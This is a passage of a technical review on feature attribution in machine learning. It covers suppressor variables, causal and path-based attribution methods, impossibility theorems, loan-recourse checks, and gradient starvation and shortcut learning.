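Editing X₂ at the model's input leaves X₁ at its recorded value, so the output rises by 1, as the gradient predicts. In the world, X₂ is a cause of X₁, and raising X₂ lowers X₁ by the same amount, so the output does not change. The target stays at 1 in every row. Editing an input is a real intervention on a program, as Janzing and colleagues argue, but it has a different effect from changing the thing that the input describes.

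Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, give a more lifelike case. A patient has eaten breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. Glucose equals 85, plus 0.4 for each gram of carbohydrate eaten, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus noise with a standard deviation of 10. If 15% of patients have diabetes, these figures imply that the best model's logit is

0.4 × glucose − 0.16 × carbohydrate − 43.7.

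The gradient for carbohydrate is negative because a large breakfast helps explain a high glucose reading, not because it protects against diabetes. For a patient who ate 60 grams and has a glucose reading of 125, the model gives a 3% chance of diabetes. If a clerk enters 0 grams and leaves the glucose at 125, the chance rises to 99.8%. If she had actually skipped breakfast, her glucose would have been 101, and the model would still have given a 3% chance.

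Glucose is a collider here, meaning that breakfast and diabetes both affect it. Breakfast and diabetes are unrelated in the population, but they become related once the glucose reading is known, because a high reading is weaker evidence of diabetes if the person ate breakfast. Using this relation is correct for prediction, even though it is not an effect of breakfast on diabetes.

### Why so many methods share the fault

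Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out what a range of methods report in Example A. Most of the results depend on the model's weights. Because a linear model has the same gradient everywhere, integrated gradients and interventional Shapley values only multiply each feature's weight by its distance from its baseline or mean, respectively. The nearest counterfactual is the closest point on the boundary between the classes, which is reached by changing every feature in proportion to its weight.

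The table gives the results for x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1, with a baseline of zero, which is also the mean of both features.

| Method | Formula for a linear model | X₁ | X₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | wⱼ | 0.70 | −0.71 |
| Integrated gradients | wⱼ(xⱼ − baselineⱼ) | 1.41 | −0.71 |
| Interventional Shapley value | wⱼ(xⱼ − meanⱼ) | 1.41 | −0.71 |
| Change needed to reach the nearest counterfactual | −f(x)wⱼ | −0.49 | 0.49 |
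| Conditional Shapley value | also depends on the data | 0.82 | −0.13 |

LIME, a popular method that fits a linear model to a network's outputs near one input, recovers the same weights up to scale. Conditional Shapley values do use the data, and they give X₂ a much smaller but nonzero score, because X₂ carries information about Y once X₁ is known, just as breakfast does once the glucose reading is known.

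Tests that remove features do not detect the problem. Replacing X₂ with its average lowers the classifier's accuracy from 97% to 87%, and shuffling its values among the cases lowers it to 81%. A high score for X₂ will therefore count in a method's favor on a test that measures how much removing high-scoring features hurts the model.

These results all concern one linear model with two features, and Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that a real suppressor will rarely be perfectly unrelated to the target. But the problem persists with more features. In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023) built synthetic images in which they knew which pixels were associated with the class, and most of the methods they tried could not distinguish those pixels from suppressors.

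### The same model in a different world

The same model can fit data with a different causal structure. Let X₁ be a patient's health before treatment, X₂ the dose of a drug, and Y the patient's health afterwards, with Y = X₁ + X₂. Doctors give larger doses to sicker patients, which can exactly offset the drug's benefit and leave dose and final health statistically unrelated. Since X₁ still equals Y − X₂, the data could be identical to those in Example B. The best model is again x₁ + x₂, with a derivative of 1 for X₂. But here one more unit of the drug does improve health by 1, so the gradient gives the correct causal effect.

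No calculation on the model or the data can tell these two worlds apart. This strongly supports the sceptics' main claim. It also counts against their standard, because a method with the statistical association property has to give the drug a score of zero. Researchers usually exclude such cases by assuming that effects do not cancel exactly. This assumption is part of the fourth condition in Cheng and colleagues' theorem on when changing a model's input reveals a direct cause.

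Interactions cause the same problem in a less contrived way. If two features are each −1 or 1 at random and the target is their product, each feature alone is independent of the target, though together they determine it. For this reason, Martin and Haufe accept that checking features one at a time is not enough. Their own example multiplies features that are 0 or 1, and each of those is in fact associated with the product, but the point holds for −1 and 1. Their alternative is a Shapley value that sets the other features by intervention instead of conditioning on them. It gives breakfast a score of zero and can still give nonzero scores to features that interact, but it requires the causal graph.

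### The case for showing the suppressor

One reply is that the classifier in Example A uses X₂, so an explanation of the classifier should include X₂. If the sensor that records X₂ breaks and returns random readings, accuracy falls to 81%, below the 87% of a classifier trained without X₂. An engineer whose attribution method scored X₂ at zero would have no reason to check that sensor.

Chen and colleagues would call a score that includes X₂ "true to the model", and they consider this the right aim for most uses of explainable AI. Haufe and colleagues agree that existing methods broadly suit a developer who wants to find and drop unused features. But they question whether the model uses X₂ in any ordinary sense, because in both of their examples the best model's output is statistically independent of X₂. The model does use X₂ in the sense that changing only a person's entry for X₂ would change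 their output. However, outputs are distributed the same way among people with high X₂ and people with low X₂, and a single score cannot express both facts.

In *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, Freiesleben and König (2023) argue that it is a misconception that one explanation technique is best, since some people want to explain the model and others want to explain the phenomenon it predicts. They also share the objection to testing a model on inputs unlike its training data, but grant that such tests help with debugging and robustness.

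The reply successfully defends the scores, but it doesn't justify the misreading that worries Haufe and colleagues, where a doctor sees age highlighted and concludes that age affects the disease.

### Debugging, discovery and advice

For debugging, a score faithful to the model is the better starting point because it shows which inputs could change the output if they were wrong, but it does not show why the model uses them. A watermark can score highly whether the model subtracts it as noise or uses it as a shortcut, and according to *Feature salience* (2026), attributions alone cannot distinguish the two cases.

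The difference matters in audits for discrimination. Suppose X₂ in Example B is a protected attribute, such as sex, that distorts a test result X₁ but has no bearing on how well someone does the job. The model gives sex a weight of 1, which removes the distortion. This model meets a common fairness criterion, demographic parity, which Raskutti and colleagues express as independence between the prediction and the protected attribute. If an auditor saw the weight and had the attribute deleted, the remaining model would use only the distorted test result, and its predictions would depend on sex.

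An audit that is faithful to the model can also miss a real dependence. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict deaths within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. They left out body mass index, so its interventional Shapley value was zero. Its conditional value was nonzero because body mass index is correlated with features the model does use. A regulator looking for a hidden stand-in for a protected attribute would want the conditional value.

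Scientists seeking discoveries need an answer about the world. Conditional scores were better for this purpose in the simulated drug-response study by Chen and colleagues, though a causal claim requires more than correlation. Cheng and colleagues point out that one useful piece of causal knowledge is often easy to obtain. An expert may not know how a thousand genes affect one another, but she usually knows which measurements come before the outcome and which come after. Both of the sceptics' examples include a feature, X₁, that is a consequence of the target, so the theorem by Cheng and colleagues does not cover them.

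Advice to a rejected loan applicant depends on what she can change. If she can correct a wrong entry on the form, the input gradient shows how the decision would change. If she has to change her circumstances, other entries will change too, and in Example B the decision would stay the same however much she changed X₂ this way. If she also wants to become more likely to repay the loan, she needs to know what causes repayment. Haufe and colleagues call it irresponsible to apply advice derived from the model's output to the target.

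### PatternLocal: correcting the weights with the data's covariance

One way to remove suppressors is to combine the model with the statistics of its training data. For linear models, Haufe and others proposed in 2014 to replace each weight with the covariance between the feature and the model's output, a score they called the pattern:

aⱼ = Cov(Xⱼ, f(X)).

In Example A, this gives X₁ a score of 0.91 and X₂ a score of exactly 0, because the positive covariance of X₂ with the first term of f cancels its negative covariance with the second. Another option is to remove the correlations between features before training. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) compares several ways of doing this on the same kind of two-feature data. Only partial regression kept the suppressor out of the best classifier.

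Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, extend the pattern to nonlinear networks with a method called PatternLocal. It first approximates the network near the input by a linear model with weights w, which can come from the gradient or from LIME. It then runs that linear model on the training examples, counting those near the input more heavily, and computes

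aⱼ = Cov(Xⱼ, w·X) / (Var(w·X) + λ),

where λ is a small constant that keeps the result stable. The formula uses the linear model's output instead of the true labels because the aim is to explain the network, and the labels would explain only the task.

They illustrate it with three features, x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d and x₃ = d, where the hidden variables s₁, s₂ and d are independent. The label is the sign of s₁s₂, so x₃ is a suppressor, and the best classifier takes the sign of (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃). In the table, the input has s₁ = 1 and s₂ = −2, and each hidden variable has a variance of 1. The PatternLocal columns show the covariance before the division.

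| Feature | Gradient of (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃) | PatternLocal, all examples weighted equally | PatternLocal, bell-shaped weighting of width 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | −2 | −2 | −0.75 |
| x₂ | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| x₃ (suppressor) | 3 | 0 | 0.5 |

The gradient ranks the suppressor highest, and PatternLocal with equal weighting removes it completely. Gjølbye and colleagues state that this works for any weighting that depends only on distance. However, their proof assumes that features have the same covariances near the input as in the whole data set, and weighting by distance changes those covariances. In the last column, the suppressor reappears. With an extremely narrow weighting, the scores become proportional to the gradient again, so there is a trade-off between being local and removing suppressors.

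The main tests used 40,000 synthetic images of Tetris-like shapes on a noisy background, where smoothing the noise turned some background pixels into suppressors. PatternLocal clearly beat the other attribution methods when the class depended on a combination of two shapes and when the shapes could move and rotate. But with moving shapes and smoothed noise, simple edge-detection filters, which don't use the network, did as well as PatternLocal or better. The filters lost this advantage on brain scans whose artificial lesions lack sharp edges.

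Gjølbye and colleagues tuned every method's settings by comparing its maps with the correct answers on a separate set of images. That makes the comparison fair, but someone explaining a real diagnosis has no correct answers to tune against. The method also needs many training examples similar to the input, and the same position has to mean roughly the same thing in each image, which is often true of medical scans but seldom of ordinary photographs.

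Even a perfect version would find only associations. It would keep the hospital's mark and, in the treatment example, discard a drug that works.

### Causal integrated gradients: routing the path along a known graph

Michiels and colleagues use causal knowledge directly. Their method, published in October 2026, passes credit back along a known causal graph. To do so, it splits each feature's movement from its baseline into a part that its causes explain and a part that is its own. The score of feature i is

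Rᵢ = ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂xᵢ)(∂xᵢ/∂α) dα + Σⱼ ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂xⱼ)(∂xⱼ/∂xᵢ)(dxᵢ/dα) dα,

where F is the network, α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input, and the sum covers the features j that i directly influences. The term before the sum is the direct effect, which counts only the feature's own part of its movement. The sum is the indirect effect through other features.

In Example B, when X₁ = −1 and X₂ = 2, with a baseline of zeros, ordinary integrated gradients give X₁ a score of −1 and X₂ a score of 2. On the causal path, X₂ has a direct effect of 2. Each unit of X₂ also lowers X₁ by 1, so X₂ has an indirect effect of −2 and a total score of 0. X₁ changes by −1 overall, and X₂ accounts for −2 of that, so X₁ gets a score of the remaining +1. The scores still add up to the output of 1, and the score of 0 for X₂ matches the effect of changing X₂ in the world.

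X₁ scores 1, but changing it in the world would change only the model's output. The target would stay the same because X₁ is a consequence of Y. The graph covers only the inputs and does not show where the target belongs among them. In Example A, the features share an unrecorded source of noise, so the graph has no arrow between them. The method therefore reduces to ordinary integrated gradients, and X₂ keeps its score of −0.71. Michiels and colleagues acknowledge that the method wrongly counts the influence of an unrecorded common cause as a direct effect.

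They tested the method in three settings. On simulated data with a known causal model, they made a reference ranking of features by the effect of intervening on each one. For features with no causes of their own, the method's ranking agreed almost perfectly with the reference. Causal Shapley values, a much slower method that also uses the causal graph, did almost as well, and ordinary integrated gradients did far worse. However, the reference ranking measured effects on the model's output, and the method received the true equations linking the features.

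In simulated gene-expression data, the method recovered the transcription factors that drove the simulation better than the other methods tested. The third setting used real blood cells, some exposed to interferon-β, an immune signalling protein. Genes that regulate the response to interferon-β stood out two to three times as strongly in the method's ranking as in the rankings from integrated gradients and DeepSHAP, a fast approximation to Shapley values. The two older methods were better at finding the genes whose activity changed most, as expected if they rank regulated genes highly and the new method ranks regulators highly.

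No one knows the true causal graph for those cells, so Michiels and colleagues took one from a curated database and checked the results against a network inferred partly from the data. Agreement between the two is encouraging but is not proof, since both may share gaps in biological knowledge. In separate tests, adding false arrows to the graph had almost no effect on the scores, while removing or reversing true ones made them worse. They describe the method as true to the data rather than to the model, advise against using it to debug a model, and recommend experiments to confirm any gene it identifies.

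## Whether path-based scores can predict the effect of changing one feature

A loan applicant who sees a high score next to "savings" will probably conclude that saving more would help. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this conclusion can be no more reliable than a random guess when the score comes from integrated gradients, which add up gradients from a baseline to the input. The proof also covers Shapley values and every other method that satisfies completeness and linearity, provided the model is about as flexible as a neural network.

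### Reading a score as a hypothesis test

Bilodeau and colleagues treat reading an attribution as a statistical test. The reader sees the scores for one input, cannot run the model, and has to answer a yes-or-no question about it. One such question is whether raising a feature by a given amount raises the output. Another is whether the output depends on the feature at all within some range around the input. The reader follows a rule that turns scores into an answer, such as "if the score is positive, answer that the output rises".

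The rule's sensitivity is the chance that it predicts a rise when the output rises, and its specificity is the chance that it predicts no rise when the output does not rise. (This sensitivity is unrelated to the axiom of the same name that integrated gradients satisfy.) Each number is the lowest chance over all the models to which it applies, so the rule does at least that well on every one of them. A coin that lands on "rises" 80% of the time has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.2 whatever the model is. The two numbers add up to 1 for any such coin, so a useful rule needs a sum above 1.

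The theorem covers methods that are complete, so that their scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), and linear. If a method uses many baselines, the average output over them takes the place of f(x′). Linearity concerns models that are a sum of separate functions, each of one feature. In such a model, each feature must get the score it would get if its own function were the whole model. For every complete and linear method, and every rule for reading its scores,

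specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

The theorem shows that satisfying both requirements does not make the scores predictive. Integrated gradients satisfy both. Sarpong and Commey summarise the result as a different claim, that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once.

### Five models with one feature

One feature is enough to start the proof. Suppose a model scores loan applications by savings alone, in thousands of dollars. An applicant has savings of 3, the baseline is 0, and she wants to know how her score would change if she had 4. The graph of each model in the table consists of two straight lines that meet where savings equal 2.

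| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 2 | Output at 3 | Output at 4 | Score for savings | Effect of going from 3 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | +1 |
| B | −2 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 5 | −1 |
| C | −2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| D | 8 | 2 | 3 | 4 | −5 | +1 |
| E | 8 | 4 | 3 | 2 | −5 | −1 |

With only one feature, completeness fixes the score at f(3) − f(0). Models A and D are identical from 2 upwards, yet one scores 5 and the other −5 because they differ below 2. We could give either model any score by changing its output at 0.

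Models A and B have the same score, so any rule based on the score must treat them alike. If a rule outputs "rises" with probability p when the score is 5, its sensitivity is at most p because of model A, and its specificity is at most 1 − p because of model B. Their sum is therefore at most 1. Comparing A with C gives the same limit for predicting whether the output depends on savings near 3.

Linearity extends the argument to many features. If the model adds up one such function per feature, each feature's score is the difference between its function's values at the input and at the baseline. We can therefore choose all the scores freely without changing the model's behaviour near the input.

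The argument relies on two assumptions. The first is that the class of models is rich enough to combine any behaviour near the input with any behaviour far away. Networks easily meet this condition. Model B, for example, is 3x − 2 − 4 · ReLU(x − 2), which needs only one hidden unit and a linear term. Linear models don't meet it, because dividing a feature's score by its distance from the baseline gives the coefficient, which predicts the effect of every change correctly. The second assumption is that the baseline lies at least partly outside the region the question is about. With a baseline of 2.5, model A would score 0.5 and model B −0.5, and the sign would give the right answer.

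A test can be useful even if its guarantee is no better than a coin toss. Integrated gradients are zero for any feature the network ignores, so a nonzero score proves that the network depends on the feature somewhere. The rule "nonzero means dependent" therefore has a specificity of 1 as a test of dependence anywhere. Its guaranteed sensitivity is 0, because a model whose output falls from 3 to 2 and then climbs back to 3 as savings change depends on savings but gives them a score of zero. The specificity and guaranteed sensitivity add up to 1, as the theorem requires.

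A method can avoid the theorem by giving up completeness and linearity, as *Matryoshka attribution* does for the internal components of language models. It learns scores that determine which components to keep. Adding the same number to every score has no effect, so only comparisons between scores are meaningful. Such a method still needs its own test, because falling outside the theorem does not show that it can predict the effect of changing a feature. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a different result, that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. It starts from the premise that equally good models may rank such features differently, whereas the theorem about path-based scores applies to one fixed model.

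### What the plain gradient guarantees

The gradient at 3 is 1 for models A and D, −1 for B and E, and 0 for C, so it separates the cases that the path-based score doesn't distinguish. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that one can answer the first question correctly using the gradient if the change is small enough. The impossibility result doesn't apply to the gradient because the gradient isn't complete and doesn't depend on how the model behaves near a distant baseline.

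The gradient predicts the effect of a small enough change, but how small depends on the model, which the applicant doesn't know. Srinivas and Fleuret used a tiny, rapid ripple to cast doubt on loss gradients. Adding that ripple to model A would change the slope from 1 to −9 at some points, and the gradient there would be right only for steps of less than about a thousandth. For any fixed step, a rich class contains a model that ripples too fast for the gradient to predict the step's effect.

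The main extension of the theorem starts from this point. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025, revised November 2026) ask what a user learns from an explanation beyond the prediction. The user starts with a class of models that might be in use and rules out those that don't give the prediction she received for her case. The explanation then lets her rule out more models. They call the explanation informative if, for some random sample of other inputs, it rules out a set of outputs that the prediction alone left possible.

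For a linear model, a gradient and a prediction together determine the whole function. But if the model also has tiny ripples, the gradient is completely uninformative, because a ripple at the applicant's position could produce any gradient there without changing the outputs for anyone else in the sample. Limiting the model's steepness does not solve this, because the gradient can still change direction abruptly. Günther and colleagues prove that gradients become informative once there is also a limit on how fast they can change.

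A limit on how fast the slope can change makes it possible to predict the effect of raising a feature. If the slope at the input is g and can change by at most β per unit, raising the feature by δ changes the output by at least gδ − βδ²/2, which is positive for any δ below 2g/β. With a slope of 1 and β = 2, every increase smaller than 1 must raise the output. Without knowing β, the applicant can't tell how small an increase must be for this guarantee to hold.

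Shapley values show the same pattern. They are informative for decision trees of limited depth but not for trees of unlimited depth. This holds even for models that add up one function per feature. In these models the Shapley value is exactly what each feature contributes at the applicant's current value, but knowing the contribution of savings of 3 need not help predict the contribution of savings of 3.1.

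### Wrong signs in a simple family of curves

Piecewise models like those in the table look contrived, so Bilodeau and colleagues also consider the smooth family f(x) = axⁿ − x. They prove that the sign of a complete and linear score disagrees with the direction of the model at least a quarter of the time. Their proof treats the baseline output as 0.

The bound is easy to check when x is spread evenly between −1 and 1 and n is a whole number above 1. With a = −1, n = 2 and a baseline of 0, f(x) = −x² − x and the score equals f(x), which is positive for negative x and negative for positive x. The slope, −2x − 1, is positive only when x is below −½. Between −½ and 0, which is a quarter of the range, the score is positive but the output falls as x increases. No other choice of a and n gives a smaller share.

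Much of this error arises because integrated gradients multiply the average slope by the signed distance from the baseline, which is negative for every x below 0. Even when a = 0 and the model is the straight line −x, the score has the wrong sign for half of all inputs. A reader who knows the baseline can divide by the distance to recover the average slope. For n = 2, the corrected sign is always right when a is between −½ and ½, where the curve never turns around within the range. At a = −1, it is still wrong for the quarter of inputs below −½. The quarter in the theorem therefore overstates the error for a reader who can make this correction, but hardly for one who receives only a list of scores, such as a loan applicant.

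### Trained networks

A guarantee that covers every model in a class can be too weak to be useful because of a few models that no training run would produce. To test the methods in practice, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight data sets and evaluated the attributions on twenty examples. On simple tabular data, methods that use only the network's behaviour near the input could outperform both integrated gradients and SHAP, the most widely used software for Shapley values. On images, every method performed close to chance.

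The tabular result fits the theory, since a local method does not mix in what happens near a distant baseline. The image result is harder to interpret. It includes methods that are not complete and linear, so those two properties can't explain it. The changes tested were presumably too large for the gradient's guarantee to apply, and the effect of editing one part of an image may be too irregular for any list of scores to predict. The result is good evidence against using the scores to predict the effects of such edits, but it does little to show that adding up gradients causes the failure.

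Whether a trained model resembles the counterexamples depends mainly on how much it curves between the baseline and the input. In *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) consider methods that are complete, linear and give zero to features the model ignores. They show that for a smooth model, any such score equals the gradient multiplied by the distance from the baseline, plus a remainder that comes entirely from the model's curvature. If the model is nearly linear, the remainder is small and the path-based score predicts the effect of small changes about as well as the gradient does.

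Their bound on the remainder assumes that a tiny change in the model can't alter the scores much. Integrated gradients violate this assumption when there are two or more features. Along the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the ripple 0.001 · sin(10,000(x₁ − x₂)) is always zero, yet it adds 10 to the score of x₁ and takes 10 from the score of x₂. But a similar bound follows directly from the definition of integrated gradients. If M is the largest curvature of the model, feature i's score differs from its gradient times its distance from the baseline by at most

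½ · M · |xᵢ − x′ᵢ| · ‖x − x′‖,

where ‖x − x′‖ is the overall distance between the input and the baseline. With features scaled from 0 to 1, that distance is at most 1.7 for a table with three columns and about 55 for a colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels. A moderate amount of curvature can therefore be harmless in a small table and ruinous in an image, which fits the experiments, although the bound is too loose to predict how any particular network will do.

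Real image networks are highly nonlinear along the path. In saturation experiments by Miglani and colleagues, the networks' logits rose steeply early on the path and then levelled off.

Models trained on tabular data can also reverse their decisions as one feature changes. Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, trained XGBoost, a popular program that combines many decision trees, to decide who should get credit. One rejected applicant was using 99% of her available credit. The model would have approved her at 66%, rejected her at 55%, and approved her again below about 50%. For another applicant, who earned $4,100 a month, the only change in income that would have led to approval was a drop of at least $581. Neither the model nor the data was designed to make attribution methods fail. Because the output of tree models changes in steps, while a network's changes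 continuously, these examples don't show how common such reversals are in networks, but they do show that ordinary training can produce them.

A follow-up paper, *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026), answers the objection that no bank would use such an erratic model. Even if most banks don't, the applicant can't assume that hers doesn't, because a well-behaved model and an erratic one may produce the same explanation for her. This is a good reply when someone has to rely on a single explanation. It is weaker for a developer who can run the model again, and the earlier paper grants that uninformative explanations may not be a big problem in debugging or exploratory work.

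### Did anyone ask that question?

A defender of integrated gradients can object that the theorem tests the scores for a purpose they were never meant to serve. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) says the goal of attribution is to measure each feature's contribution to the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for the baseline. *GNN-VIEW* (2026) uses integrated gradients this way for models of the Earth system. Its baseline is the average climate, and a positive score marks a feature that pushes the prediction above the model's output for average conditions. A forecaster who wants to know why today's prediction is unusual doesn't need to know how it would change if one temperature reading rose slightly.

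The defence is clearly right in the savings example. Models A and B both give savings a score of 5 because having 3 rather than nothing raises the output by 5, however the models behave above 3. The defence is weaker with several features, since the scores divide up the total difference and need not equal the effect of any single change. It also fails whenever a score implies advice. If a bank lists "savings" as a main reason for refusal, the applicant may infer that saving more would help, and the theorem is about that inference.

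A defender of path-based scores could use the same applicant with savings of 4 as the baseline. Only savings would then differ, so its score would equal the effect of the change, apart from the sign. But the integral would be unnecessary, because running the model twice and subtracting the outputs gives the same number.

### Running the model instead

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend evaluating the model repeatedly, which can often answer a precise question better than interpreting an attribution. To learn whether more savings would help, a bank changes the savings entry, runs the model at several values and looks at the outputs. The same approach works for checking whether the output depends on a suspected spurious feature.

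Querying the model directly is practical for testing a few specific changes, but not for finding every change that might matter. Testing ten values for each of twenty columns in a table takes 200 runs, which is comparable to the number of gradient evaluations that integrated gradients usually needs. Testing every combination of those values would take 10²⁰ runs. For a colour image of 256 by 256 pixels, changing each number once takes about 200,000 runs, and changing every pair takes about 19 billion.

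It also leaves gaps between the values tested. A bank that tried only 66% credit use for the first applicant would wrongly assure her that anything lower was safe. Random sampling reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. Cheon and colleagues drew 500 permitted values for each feature of each rejected applicant. If at least 1% of the permitted values would lead to approval, the chance that all 500 draws miss them is at most 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%.

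A feature's responsiveness score is the share of permitted changes to it that lead to approval. If an applicant with three loans would be approved with two or none but not with one, the number of loans scores ⅔. Permitted changes exclude impossible ones, such as becoming younger, and include effects on other features, so a longer account history also makes the applicant older.

The comparison with SHAP shows that nonlinearity is only part of the problem. On a data set of home-equity loans, 77.3% of the SHAP explanations for a logistic regression, whose logit is linear, did not include any feature that could reverse the decision on its own. Many of these failures were unavoidable, because only 41.0% of refused applicants could get approval by changing one feature. SHAP highlighted at least one such feature for 22.7% of refused applicants, or a little over half of those for whom one existed.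 In the remaining failures, SHAP highlighted features that the applicant could not change, or could not change by enough.

Günther and colleagues combine the two approaches by attaching the results of such checks to the explanation. One of their cards, for a decision tree trained on German credit data, advises an applicant without savings to open an account and deposit 100 marks. It also states that any larger amount would work, that the advice no longer applies if she opens a checking account, and that changing jobs may alter the decision. The applicant can't run the bank's model to find this out herself, so they make the bank responsible for doing the checks and stating the conditions under which the advice holds.

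## Whether training gives causal features weak gradients

A bank that runs its loan model at several levels of savings may find that the decision hardly changes, even if savings strongly affect whether people repay. The input gradient for savings would then be small, which correctly reflects how little the model uses the feature. But the gradient can also be misleadingly small when the model relies heavily on savings, if its output has saturated and is flat around a particular applicant. A better attribution method can correct for saturation, but a model that barely uses a causal feature needs different training.

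Both problems can affect non-causal features too. Ordinary training favours features that predict the target well and are easy to learn, whether or not they cause it. Saturation can weaken the gradient of any feature that a model uses heavily, including a spurious one.

### Prediction error has no preference for causes

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, give an example of a model that neglects a cause because doing so improves its predictions. A feature X₁ causes the target Y, which in turn causes X₂:

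Y = X₁ + N and X₂ = Y + M,

where N and M are independent noise with variances s and 1. Suppose a linear model predicts aX₁ + bX₂. Substituting the two equations gives its error:

Y − aX₁ − bX₂ = (1 − a − b)X₁ + (1 − b)N − bM.

Since X₁, N and M are independent and average zero, the mean squared error is

(1 − a − b)² Var(X₁) + (1 − b)² s + b².

Choosing a = 1 − b removes the term with X₁. The rest is smallest when its derivative with respect to b, which is 2b − 2(1 − b)s, equals zero. This gives

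a = 1/(1 + s) and b = s/(1 + s).

| Noise variance s | Weight on the cause | Weight on the effect | Error of the best model | Error using only the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 9 |

With s = 9, the effect is a much better guide to Y than the cause, so it gets nine times the weight. A model that used only the cause would have ten times the error. More data would not help, because these weights are the best even with unlimited data.

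The gradient of this model is (0.1, 0.9) at every input. This describes the model correctly but is nearly the reverse of the causal effects in the world, where raising X₁ by 1 raises Y by 1 and raising X₂ does not change Y. The model's output still follows the cause. When X₁ rises by 1 in the world, X₂ also rises by 1, so the output rises by 0.1 + 0.9 = 1, the same as Y. The weak gradient on X₁ shows only that the model gets most of its information about X₁ through X₂.

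The model fails when something breaks the link between Y and X₂. If the sensor that records X₂ sticks at a million, the prediction is off by about 900,000, while a model that used only X₁ would be unaffected. Even a milder change, such as s falling from 9 to 0.1 after training, leaves the trained model with an error of 0.81, compared with 0.1 for the model that uses only X₁.

Whether the weak gradient is a defect therefore depends on the task. A chest X-ray mostly shows the effects of disease, and a hospital wants a diagnosis based on them. A model that makes this diagnosis would be a poor guide to preventing the disease.

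### How an easily learned feature can starve others

In the regression example, neglecting the cause improves the predictions, but training can also neglect a feature that would have helped. Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018) named one way this happens "gradient starvation" in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*. The term refers to the gradients that drive training, which are those of the loss with respect to the weights. If the weights for a feature never grow, the network stays insensitive to that feature, so the feature's input gradient is also small.

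For two classes, let the margin m be the logit of the correct class minus the logit of the other. The usual loss is ln(1 + e^(−m)), and the magnitude of its slope is 1/(1 + e^m). This factor scales each example's contribution to the weight updates, and it falls from 0.5 at a margin of 0 to about 0.007 at a margin of 5. A feature that quickly gives most examples a large margin therefore shrinks the updates from which the network could have learned other features.

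A model with two weights shows the effect. Its logit is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and both weights start at zero. In the training data, x₁ is always 3 for one class and −3 for the other, while x₂ is 1 for the first class and −1 for the second, so either feature alone identifies the class. Each update changes w₁ three times as much as w₂. When the margin reaches 5, w₁ is 1.5 and w₂ is 0.5, so x₁ contributes 4.5 of the margin and x₂ only 0.5. If x₁ had been missing from the data, x₂ would have contributed all 5 at the same margin. If x₁ had been 10 or −10, x₂ would have contributed about 0.05.

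Tachet des Combes and colleagues prove a limit on how well a network with one hidden layer learns a rare feature while it learns a common one. All examples of a class contain the common feature, a tenth of them also contain the rare one, and neither feature appears in the other class. By the time the network is 99.99% confident of the class from the common feature, it is at most 72% confident from the rare feature alone. Rarity by itself would produce the same limit, since a feature in a tenth of the examples gets a tenth of the updates even if the updates never shrink.

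Their experiment with photographs is closer to the problem of spurious features. They brightened the dogs and darkened the cats in a set of pictures, then trained a standard network to tell the animals apart. It correctly classified 100% of new pictures altered in the same way but only 43.2% of unaltered ones, which is worse than chance. The network had learned to use brightness, even though the training pictures still showed whiskers and ears.

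Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, show that a small change in the data can make a network ignore a feature. They trained a network with 500 hidden units to separate two classes of points on a plane. When no straight line could separate the classes, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. They then shifted the points slightly, so that a straight line could separate the classes with a margin of 0.1. The network now used the horizontal coordinate and ignored the vertical one, although its boundary ran very close to the points. Longer training, dropout, a different optimiser and a different architecture did not restore the curved boundary. A near-zero gradient for the vertical coordinate would correctly show that this network ignores it.

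They define one feature as starving another if a network trained on data where the first is stronger responds less to the second, as happened to x₂ when x₁ went from 3 to 10. They prove that this occurs in an idealised, extremely wide network with two interacting features of unequal strength. The "features" in the proof are combinations of the network's weights, so the theorem does not identify which pixels will be starved. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) points out that the proof does not explicitly show gradients diminishing during training.

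Their remedy, spectral decoupling, replaces the usual penalty on large weights with a penalty on large logits. They tested it on classifying celebrities' hair colour, where blond men made up only 0.85% of the training photographs. Accuracy on the worst-performing group rose from 40% to 83%, while average accuracy fell from 94.6% to 91.6%.

### Shortcuts in current models

Shortcut learning is reliance on features that are easy to use but unreliable. In 2020, Shah and others tested how strongly networks can prefer easy features. Each image joined a handwritten digit to a photograph, with a 0 beside a car for one class and a 1 beside a truck for the other. Either half was enough to identify the class. According to *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026), the trained networks relied entirely on the digit, and replacing the photograph did not change their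 answers. Scaling up, regularization, adversarial training and combining several networks made no difference.

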